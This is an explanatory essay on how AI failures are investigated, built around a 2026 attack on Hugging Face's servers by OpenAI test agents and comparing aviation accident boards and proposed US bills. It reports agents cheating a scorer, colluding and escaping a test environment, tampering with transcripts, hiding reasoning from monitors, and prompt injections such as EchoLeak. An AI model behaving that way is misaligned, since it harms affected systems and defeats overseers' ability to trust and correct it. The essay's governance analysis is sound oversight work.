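# Independent investigation of AI failures and the preservation of evidence

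## What an investigation of an AI failure is for

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused serious harm or came close to causing it. An investigation is an inquiry into what happened, why, and what would stop it from happening again. Investigating is awkward because the organisation that knows most about the failure is usually the one whose system failed, and it owns the records and has the most to lose from them.

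In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that act through software tools. Three outside researchers later examined the attack, but they could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and worked from the records that OpenAI gave them (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

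Public information is a poor substitute for such records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out the sensitive material that would show why a system did what it did. Sometimes even the developer has trouble working out the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The company said that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause this. An outsider probably could not have tested that explanation without the training records.

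Definitions of an incident also vary, and in law the definition decides whether anyone has to report the event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes near misses. The European Union's AI Act covers only harm that has occurred, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 mostly requires harm too, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A definition that includes near misses is more useful for preventing future failures, because a near miss can have the same causes as a disaster.

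### Agents, transcripts and scorers

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions, such as browsing the web or running commands on a computer, whereas a simple chatbot only answers in text. An agent is built around a model. The model's weights are the numbers set during training, and nobody can run the model again without them. Ordinary code around the model, called scaffolding, gives it instructions and passes its commands to the tools.

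A transcript is the stored record of one run of an agent. It contains the agent's inputs, reasoning and actions, and the results of those actions. Most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The reasoning, called the chain of thought, is text that the model writes before or between its actions. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought openly contained a plan to cheat. They also cite evidence that models penalised for such reasoning can learn to hide it, so an investigator cannot treat the chain of thought as a complete account of why an agent acted.

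Developers commonly test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment that they try to isolate from the internet and other systems. A program called a scorer often checks the agent's work and determines whether the agent has passed. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. An agent that tries to fool the scorer may tamper with its own transcript, the record an investigator will later need.

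### Investigation, audit, evaluation and litigation

Outside scrutiny of an AI company can take several forms, and people use the terms for them loosely. The forms differ in the questions they are meant to answer and in what they produce.

| Activity | Question | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | What caused this event, and what would prevent another? | Findings on causes and recommendations |
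| Audit | Does the organisation or system conform to a stated standard? | An opinion on conformity |
| Pre-release evaluation | What can the model do, and under what conditions? | Test results that inform a decision on release |
| Legal proceeding | Is someone liable or guilty? | A judgment, with any penalty or order |

A pre-release evaluation tries to anticipate how a model might fail. OpenAI describes outside testing before release as added evidence for its deployment decisions, and has also argued that a useful evaluation report should state which claim the test was meant to support and what tools and software surrounded the model. Such testing is limited because testers look for failures they have already thought of. Sidhu and colleagues write that real use can produce failures that no prior assessment anticipates, and that incident analysis exists to find their causes. The Hugging Face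 attack complicates this distinction because the incident took place within an evaluation.

An audit has a related weakness. It checks a company against a standard written beforehand, and a company can meet every clause of that standard and still have a failure the drafters did not foresee.

In practice the categories overlap. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations would work with access to its internal systems. One of them, Apollo Research, is to test four claims, including the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Auditors also check claims against evidence, although these claims are specific to the project and are not clauses of a public standard. Another, Goodfire, will help to monitor and debug training runs. This is closer to consultancy, as the "primary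 audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. None of the four is tasked with explaining a particular past event, so none of this work is an investigation in the sense used in accident inquiry, however deep the access.

On the same day, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The state wants injunctions, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. No court had ruled on any of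 this when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

A court and a safety investigator may care about different parts of the same event. A misleading public statement may create liability even if it did nothing to cause the attack, and an important cause may be nobody's legal fault. Wijk and colleagues report that an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the target programs were impossible to break into by the permitted route, a flaw the test's designers had not intended. Agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, and in doing so they found each other. Anyone who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know this, even if it helps neither side in court.

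### Why aviation keeps blame out

In aviation, the sole objective of an accident investigation is "the prevention of accidents and incidents", and apportioning blame or liability is ruled out as a purpose. This rule is paragraph 3.1 of Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the 1944 treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) reproduces the paragraph, and United Kingdom legislation repeats it almost word for word under the heading *Purpose of the investigation of accidents and incidents*.

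The no-blame rule exists partly because a mechanic who expects a prosecutor to read her statement has good reason to say very little. For the same reason, Annex 13 has a paragraph on the non-disclosure of records. In March 2006 ICAO's council approved new provisions to protect safety information, and Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Applauds ICAO Amendment to Annex 13* (2006) urged member countries to support them. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, an article in the journal *Air and Space Law*, links investigators' opportunity to review crucial evidence to the no-blame rule only in combination with their independence.

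The rule also affects how far back an inquiry goes. A court may have no need to look further once it has found the person at fault, but an investigator concerned with prevention keeps going. Ezell and colleagues describe a scheme used in aviation that runs from the unsafe act, through the conditions around it and the supervision of the people involved, up to the practices of the whole organisation. They propose a similar chain for AI agents. Suppose hidden text on a web page makes an agent send a user's private information to a stranger. The person who planted the text is the obvious one to blame, but the developer could have filtered the agent's inputs better or blocked it from sites known to carry such text, and these are the findings that would protect the next user.

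The argument from candour applies only partly to AI. An impending lawsuit does not change what a transcript contains, although it may make the company that holds it less willing to hand it over. Candour matters more for the engineers, who can explain how the test came about and what the data leave out. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had assembled the datasets they were using.

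Critics of the no-blame approach can fairly object that it shields wrongdoers. If investigators may not assign fault and must keep some of their evidence confidential, a negligent company can receive a report of technical recommendations and face no consequences. The usual reply is that the rule grants nobody immunity. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) says that any judicial or administrative proceedings on blame or liability are to be separate from the safety investigation, so a prosecutor can still bring a case.

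That reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the prosecutor can get evidence another way, and the California case shows why this may be difficult. In its complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general, and the allegation is unproven. If it is true, a separate prosecution offers less reassurance than it seems to, because the prosecutor and the safety investigator depend on the same custodian (the person or organisation that holds a record and can keep, alter, disclose or delete it).

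Separation can also fail when a safety investigation is ended early or handed entirely to another organisation. In March 2026 ICAO reported that this had happened to some accident investigations, so that the final safety report came late or never appeared. It was concerned about recent accidents with suspected links to deliberate interference, where security and political interests are strong. ICAO's council responded with Amendment 20 to Annex 13, which clarifies that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidential material without delay. The amendment does not apply until 23 November 2028.

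### The five parts of independence

An investigation is independent when no party whose conduct is in question controls its scope, access, findings or publication. An inquiry can be much more independent in some respects than in others, so it is more accurate to ask separately who appoints and pays the investigators, who sets the scope, and who controls access to the evidence and publication.

OpenAI invited the three researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. In aviation, the country where an accident happened is normally responsible for investigating it and gives the work to a specialised authority. That country may still have a conflict of interest if it has something to hide, so ICAO's new guidance suggests that it could delegate the investigation to another country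 or a regional body, or invite observers.

Working by invitation also affects the investigator. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew their work might discourage other AI developers from letting outsiders in, and that this influenced some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

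METR took no fee from OpenAI, as is its policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The team estimates that it used about $400,000 in credits over six days. It needed them because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so AI agents had to do most of the work. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. A statement that no money changed hands is useful, but it does not show that the investigators could have done the work without the company's help.

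**Scope.** An inquiry's terms of reference set out in writing which questions it may ask, which period it covers and what it may publish. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July 2026, and agreed seven questions with the researchers, including one it had asked them to add. The agreement left out how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned remedies were adequate. The short time on site is a practical reason for a narrow scope. But the sole objective of an aviation investigation is prevention, and by that standard the omissions are large, because prevention depends heavily on the matters left out. Readers can see this because Wijk and colleagues listed what they had not been free to examine. Without such a list, control over scope is hard to detect, because there are no deleted findings on matters the investigators weren't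 allowed to examine.

The researchers could request data, and OpenAI supplied more on several occasions. It also extended the original two-day visit to six days after they reported gaps. That is to the company's credit, but the researchers could not have compelled it to do either. Annex 13 gives rights even to some outsiders. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, a state with a special interest, for example because its citizens were among those involved, may appoint an expert who can visit the scene and see the factual information that the state in charge releases.

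The dispute over OpenAI's November programme is mainly about access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and can choose which employees Apollo's assessors speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI says that assessors receive some of the same internal resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and saved versions of models.

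OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the Hugging Face report except a high-level description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The researchers' safeguard was a statement on the first page about whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. Apollo Research has since obtained somewhat firmer terms, which the newsletter writer thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

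Deciding when findings appear is also a form of control. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI set out for outside assessors in September 2026 include time to fix problems before the findings appear. Such a delay is reasonable when a report would reveal a weakness that others could exploit, but it needs a limit. The law firm DAC Beachcroft explains that Annex 13 requires the state conducting an investigation to publish a final report as soon as possible, within twelve months where practicable, and to publish recurring interim statements if it needs longer.

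## Who orders an inquiry and what powers it has

No US agency is permanently responsible for finding out why AI systems fail, so someone has to order each inquiry, usually the company whose system failed. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic largely control both the investigation and the public reporting when their models escape a test environment and reach live systems.

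A company can also invite outsiders to investigate, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. A regulator or a committee of a parliament or of Congress can open an inquiry whether or not the company agrees. AI lacks the kind of standing accident board that transport has, with staff and legal powers in place before a crash happens.

### What sets an inquiry going

A company can start an internal review within hours, but only once it has noticed that something went wrong. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's Medicare health scheme. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, according to Johnson. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government email inbox. Unless someone in Australia had spotted the breach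 independently, nobody there could have ordered an inquiry for more than two months. By contrast, US federal regulations require the operator of an aircraft to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately after an accident.

Regulators and legislators mostly rely on what a company discloses or what reporters find out. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September 2026 over the Hugging Face breach (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, has a wider investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, which an FTC official confirmed on 30 September (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). That work began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios (*FTC probes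 OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*), so a regulator can evidently act before a company discloses an incident, though nothing requires it to.

A statute can make reporting or investigation mandatory by listing the events that require it, but the list has to cover the right events. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, would require covered incidents to be reported to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) and must involve a system that its operator offers to third parties. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and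 involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so a company could plausibly argue that the bill doesn't cover the event that prompted it.

The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since testers provoke bad behaviour all the time and a duty to report every instance would overwhelm the department. But the drafters could have excluded only tests whose effects stay inside the test. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* proposes triggers that work this way, including unauthorised access and escape from an assigned scope. These triggers depend on what an agent did, whether or not it was being evaluated at the time.

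### Who chooses the questions and the people

In an internal review, management picks the reviewers and can narrow the questions or stop the work. Invited outsiders work under whatever terms they can negotiate, as the researchers at OpenAI did.

A regulator is more independent of the company but more limited in what it may ask. The FTC mainly asks whether a company has engaged in unfair or deceptive practices. If a badly designed test made an attack more likely, but nobody deceived or unfairly injured a consumer, the test's design may be of little use to the FTC's lawyers, even if it helps explain the attack. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also describes a debate over whether developers can be held responsible for what their agents do under FTC regulations or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A regulator may have to establish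 that the law applies before it can investigate the cause of an incident.

Congressional committees can ask about almost anything that might bear on legislation, but the chair and the majority decide who gets to ask. When House members arranged interviews in December 2026 with the chief executive and general counsel of the chip maker Nvidia over alleged evasion of export controls, the Intelligence Committee took no part. Jim Himes, a Democrat on that committee, blamed its chairman's decision and said it might delay getting to the truth, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

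Elections can also change who holds the power to subpoena. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take over that power when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. An inquiry that a Republican chair began in September can keep it after that date only if a Democratic chair chooses to continue the inquiry. The inquiry will also compete with others for attention. Those that Hendrix and Jackson list from lawmakers' own statements include Nvidia's chip sales, Google's treatment of schools that disable AI for their pupils, and the technology companies that work for DHS. A committee with this many targets could easily hold two hearings on an AI attack and then turn to another subject.

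### Getting the evidence and publishing the result

Invited investigators can ask a company for records, but the company can decline. Legislatures and regulators can compel the company to produce them, though often more slowly than their formal powers suggest.

The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, a court-enforceable order to hand over documents, answer written questions or testify. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena. If the recipient refuses to comply, the House or Senate can refer the case to the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch and may decide not to prosecute. The Senate can also sue to enforce its subpoenas. Either course can take months. A company can also respond to a demand but hand over very little, as California alleges OpenAI did.

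Australian parliamentary committees can also summon witnesses and documents. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, either house can fine a corporation up to $25,000 for contempt, a trivial sum for a company like OpenAI. It can imprison a person for up to six months, which might persuade an executive who lives in Sydney to comply. For the Services Australia breach, many of the relevant engineers and records are presumably in the United States, where an Australian summons has little practical force. The Act also stops courts from using a witness's evidence to Parliament to question whether that evidence was true. This encourages witnesses to be frank but puts anyone who later sues at some disadvantage.

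A company can keep its internal review private. An FTC investigation is normally confidential and may end in a complaint, a settlement or a decision to close the file, and the public might never learn what caused the incident even if the staff found out. The great advantage of a legislative hearing is that it is open to the public. But members usually have only a few minutes each to ask questions, and the executives who testify may know little about how an evaluation was put together. A committee's written report can go into much more detail, although the majority writes it and the minority may publish a different version.

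### The National Transportation Safety Board

People who want an accident investigator for AI usually have the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in mind. Title 49 of the United States Code requires it to investigate civil aviation accidents in the United States, whether or not the airline wants an investigation, though the board can decide how much detail each case deserves. It also investigates serious railway, marine and pipeline accidents, and selected highway crashes.

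The president appoints the five members of the National Transportation Safety Board, with the Senate's consent, for five-year terms. No more than three may come from one party. Until 1975 the board was part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the aviation regulator, so investigators were examining their own department's work. Congress separated the board from the department in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, stating that no agency could do this work properly unless it was wholly separate from the rest of the government.

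NTSB investigators may enter an accident site and inspect records, and the board can subpoena documents and witnesses and go to a federal court if someone refuses. Its investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies. Those agencies may still investigate, and they can take part in the board's inquiry but not in its decision on the probable cause. This limit matters because the regulator may have approved the faulty part. The airline and the manufacturer usually contribute experts too, which carries obvious risks.

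The NTSB must give up its investigative priority to the Federal Bureau of Investigation if the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, decides that an accident may have been an intentional criminal act. An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers does something that would probably be a crime if a person did it on purpose. If a statute creating an AI board included the same exception, prosecutors could take over many of the cases the board was meant to investigate. The statute would have to specify whose intent counts when nobody told the agent to attack.

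The NTSB can make recommendations, but it can't make rules, impose fines or ground an aircraft. When it addresses a recommendation to the transportation secretary, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A private company has no such duty. The NTSB's limited powers are sometimes a weakness, since a recommendation can go unheeded for years. But if its investigators also wrote the safety rules, they would have to decide after each crash whether their own rules had failed.

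### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States briefly had something like an accident board for computer security. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021. It was part of the Department of Homeland Security, its members came from government and industry, and it had no subpoena power.

The board was still quite tough. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) examined how hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board also got Microsoft to correct an explanation, published in September 2023, of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. Microsoft admitted to the board that November that the explanation was inaccurate, but corrected it publicly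 only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Without questions from an outside body, the inaccurate version might have stood for much longer.

Microsoft cooperated, and a company that sells so much software to the government has good reason to. Another company might not. DHS evidently saw the problem, because it drafted legislation, which its cybersecurity agency published as CISA's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*, to put the board into statute and give it a subpoena. (CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.)

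Under the draft, the board's chair would normally begin with a request. If the response was inadequate, the federal members could approve a subpoena by a two-thirds vote, and the attorney general could ask a court to enforce it. Members from outside government could not vote on subpoenas, presumably because some might work for a competitor. They would also have to recuse themselves from any review in which their employer had a financial interest.

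The draft gave companies a reason to cooperate before they were subpoenaed. Material that a company supplied voluntarily would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and no regulator could take enforcement action against the company based on that material alone. Subpoenaed material would not get these protections automatically, so a company that expected to have to hand over its documents eventually would do better to volunteer them. Prosecutors and regulators could still pursue the same facts from other sources, so the protection falls well short of immunity.

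The draft was much weaker on independence. The homeland security secretary would appoint up to 20 members, choose the chair, receive the report, and share the report "or portions thereof" with the public. The board could not subpoena government bodies, so if an agency's negligence had contributed to an incident, the board would have to rely on that agency to cooperate voluntarily.

Congress never enacted it. ExecutiveGov reports that President Trump abolished the board in January 2025 to cut costs. The acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, wrote in a memo that committee work would focus solely on the department's mission and strategic priorities. The board had been reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against American telecommunications companies, and the review ended without a report. Senators later asked Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary,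 to restore the board, and warned that dismissing its members was harming cyber defence.

A president can use a memo to end an inquiry body that was created by presidential order. A body created by statute has more protection, though perhaps less than it used to, since Trump removed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 before his term was up.

### The two bills of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, whose design is close to the NTSB's. On 18 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA.

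| | NTSB | Markey's board | ROOT CAUSE board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in government | Independent agency | Independent entity that coordinates with the commerce secretary | Inside CISA, part of DHS |
| Members | Five, with at most three from one party | Five, with at most three from one party | Rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
| What it examines | Transport accidents | Major cyber incidents, near misses and failures of oversight | Major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI |
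| How a case opens | By law, for aviation accidents | No voting rule reported | By majority vote, under published criteria |
| Access to records | Subpoena and inspection | Subpoena | Rules on access to information, with no subpoena reported |
| Power to preserve records | Regulations bind aircraft operators | None reported | None reported |
| Enforcement or liability | None | None | None |

The bills differ most on subpoena power. ExecutiveGov says Markey's bill includes the power to subpoena the information and evidence that an investigation needs. Infosecurity Magazine mentions rules on access to information in the ROOT CAUSE Act, but how useful those rules could be depends on what happens when a company refuses. If the new board had to rely on consent, it would have the same limitation that the Cyber Safety Review Board had when it started.

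A power to require that records be preserved may be just as important, because a subpoena can't recover a file that somebody has already deleted. No published account of either bill mentions such a power. The older DHS draft would have let the board use an existing law under which government bodies can require communications and cloud providers to keep specified records while legal process is pending. That law was written for telephone companies and email services, and it may not cover the transcripts of a developer's internal tests.

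Placing the board inside CISA creates a conflict of interest. On the same day as the ROOT CAUSE Act, House Republicans introduced the AI INSIGHT Act, under which CISA would help federal agencies secure the AI agents on their networks. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* says this help would include guidance and operational assistance. If both bills passed and one of those agents then caused a breach, a board within CISA might have to judge CISA's own advice. The NTSB was in a similar position until Congress made it independent in the 1970s.

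Markey's board would have a different conflict, because the president, who has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation, would appoint its members. The limit on members from one party and the need for Senate confirmation would help, but a president who disliked the board could leave seats empty. The ROOT CAUSE Act's requirement for a majority vote protects companies from a chair with a grudge, but it also lets a reluctant board avoid an embarrassing case without giving a reason, unless the published criteria are specific enough to show that the case qualified.

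Neither bill is law, and both will lapse if they have not passed by 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably need to begin again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Markey's approach is better placed than it was in September, but the Senate majority is four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate, and both majorities are far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The ROOT CAUSE Act has a sponsor from each party, which may matter more than the strength of its powers.

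### Who pays the inspector

Independence is hard to measure because there is usually no honest report to compare with a biased one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that avoided this problem.

Factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute had to obtain regular environmental audits. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client. In an experiment, researchers left some factories under this system and randomly moved others to a new one, which assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians remeasured the same pollutants at some of the factories, and later in the experiment auditors earned more if their readings had been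 accurate.

The auditors' readings under the ordinary system clustered just below the legal limit, while the repeat measurements were often above it. Auditors under the new system reported much more truthfully and were far less likely to pass a factory that exceeded the limit. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because a favourable report had become harder to buy.

This is good evidence that inspectors respond to whoever controls their income, but it does not isolate the effect of payment, because the new system changed several things at once. Random assignment and central payment removed the threat of losing a client, and repeat measurements made a false report risky. An AI company that paid its assessors through a neutral fund, but still chose them and let nobody check their work, would be adopting only part of that system.

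One-off inquiries differ from these audits in three other ways. First, a second technician can take another reading from the same chimney a week later, but an AI attack happens once, and nobody can check the findings independently if the company holds the only transcripts and lets one team see them for six days. Second, Gujarat had enough auditors to make random assignment practical, whereas very few people outside the large AI laboratories have ever reconstructed what hundreds of agents did. Third, the auditors reported numbers that could be right or wrong, while an investigator of an AI failure makes judgments about causes, on which two honest investigators might disagree.

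The incentive also seems to apply to investigators who depend on invitations, even if they take no fee. A legislature could weaken this incentive by letting a public body choose the investigators and pay them from a levy on developers. The experiment supports that change, but to get the rest of the benefit, the public body would also need to keep a full copy of the evidence so that a second team could check the first team's work.

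### Whether AI needs an accident board

The argument for a standing board is that the other kinds of inquiry have gaps. Invited outsiders may have the technical skill but can't compel cooperation. The FTC and a congressional committee can, but the FTC looks for breaches of the law, and the committee may lose interest or change leadership after an election. A standing board could combine the power to compel with technical staff and a duty to publish. Markey's board would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts, and ExecutiveGov says it would have to report its findings publicly.

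A shortage of qualified people is probably the most serious practical objection. Congress seems to recognise it, since another of the November bills, the BRIDGE AI Act, would create a pilot programme to bring AI specialists into CISA from companies, universities and national laboratories. People who come from AI companies may own shares in them or hope to return, so strict conflict rules would shrink the pool further. Investigators also need computing power. The team at OpenAI got it free from the company, and a board that could not afford enough of it would be unable to analyse the transcripts it obtained. These are reasons to fund a small permanent staff now. An agency that starts recruiting after a disaster will have to borrow experts from the companies it is investigating.

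Slowness is another drawback of boards. The outside researchers published their report on the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it happened. NTSB investigations often take more than a year, by which time an AI developer may have replaced the model and rewritten much of the software around it. A board could issue urgent recommendations early, as the NTSB sometimes does, and publish the full report later, but it would still have to work faster than aviation investigators are used to.

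A board can read sensitive evidence without publishing it. Companies can fairly say that the evidence is dangerous to share, since it may describe unrepaired weaknesses or include material that would help a competitor. The NTSB listens to cockpit voice recordings that the law forbids it to release, and publishes the relevant words in a transcript. The DHS draft would have required members from outside government to hold security clearances. It is harder to settle who decides what stays secret. A company, or a cabinet secretary with a political interest in the result, could withhold a finding because it is embarrassing rather than because it is dangerous.

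The present bills in particular leave it unclear what would trigger an inquiry. Johnson writes that Markey's board would review agent-led hacks that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Many developers rely on Hugging Face, but lawyers could dispute whether its servers are critical infrastructure. The Services Australia portal is not a US federal system. The bill's provision on near misses and its voluntary, anonymised reporting system might bring in some of these cases, but a voluntary system will miss the companies with the most to hide.

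Both bills are also about cybersecurity. The flattering GPT-4o update involved no hacking, so neither board would have had an obvious reason to investigate it, or to investigate a medical model that gave thousands of patients the wrong advice. A board for AI failures in general would need to define the cases it covers by the severity of the harm that occurred or nearly occurred, and be free to take up unusual cases on its own initiative.

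Poor records inside government could also hinder an inquiry. ExecutiveGov cites an inspector general's review at the Department of Agriculture, which found that 73 of the department's 82 identified AI uses lacked authorisation to operate and did not appear in its cybersecurity tracking system. A board investigating one of those 73 might first have to establish what the system was and who had been running it.

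The remaining concern is that inquiries may duplicate one another. By November 2026 the Hugging Face attack had already drawn in California's attorney general and a US senator, while the FTC was pursuing its own wider inquiry. Congress was also considering bills that would give DHS and CISA more duties. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy want criminal and civil liability for developers who fail to take reasonable precautions against hacking by their agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Murphy spoke of prison time for the heads of AI companies. Jurisdiction is contested within Congress too. Lau and colleagues note a report that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

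A new investigative board would add to the competing demands for the same documents unless it had priority over other investigators. In aviation, the safety investigator has priority, and other federal agencies have to work around its investigation. Priority would be especially valuable for AI if the Hawley and Murphy bill became law, because a safety investigator would want to reach the engineers before prosecutors did. A federal priority rule would not by itself restrain state attorneys general, and states have been among the most active investigators so far. The published accounts of the two board bills mention no priority rule. Without one, a company's lawyers could tell every witness to wait until the litigation was over before speaking to the board.

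## What records an AI failure leaves behind

A subpoena is of little use to an investigator who does not know which records exist. The evidence of an AI failure is scattered across many systems, and engineers created most of it for other purposes, such as debugging.

The framework that Ezell and colleagues published in 2025 is the closest thing to a checklist. It starts with the possible causes of an incident and identifies the records that could confirm or rule out each one.

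### Matching causes to records

The framework has three groups of causes. One group, system factors, covers problems in how developers built the agent, which stay the same whoever is using it. These problems can come from the training data, the training method, the scaffolding or the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations because of a change to its system prompt, a cause that nobody could have found by reading what users had typed.

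Contextual factors are specific to one use of the agent. The task may be vague, a tool may be unavailable or give the agent more access than it needs, or a web page may contain hidden instructions.

The third group, cognitive errors, covers mistakes in how the agent handled the task. An agent can miss a relevant input, misunderstand it, choose badly between possible actions, or carry out a sensible action wrongly. Ezell and colleagues imagine a coding agent adding payments to a website. It might overlook existing code, fail to grasp that a subscription means charging the customer repeatedly, build its own card form when a safer one was available, or leave out error handling. The term "cognitive" describes visible flaws in behaviour and does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind. Classifying these errors still takes judgement, because if an agent ignores a warning halfway down a long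 page, the record may not show whether it missed the warning or misjudged its importance.

The framework also divides the evidence into three groups: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Documentation mostly helps identify system factors, while tool information mostly helps identify contextual ones. Few records help identify cognitive errors, and those are mainly the agent's reasoning, its actions and the timestamps. So if a company hands over all its design documents but no transcripts, an investigator can criticise the design but can't tell what the agent got wrong.

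Public information only partly explains EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An email containing hidden instructions could make this office assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could tell that the surrounding software had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The two faults may need different repairs. To tell which occurred, an investigator would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

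### An inventory of the evidence

The table sets out the main kinds of record, with the question that each helps to answer.

| Record | Question | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, including chains of thought | What did the agent receive, write and do, and in what order? | The company running the agent |
| System prompts and settings | What standing instructions and what degree of randomness applied? | The developer, or a customer that built a product on the model |
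| Model weights and version history | Which model was it, and had a recent update changed it? | The developer |
| Scaffolding code and its logs | What did the surrounding software pass on, block or alter? | Whoever built the agent |
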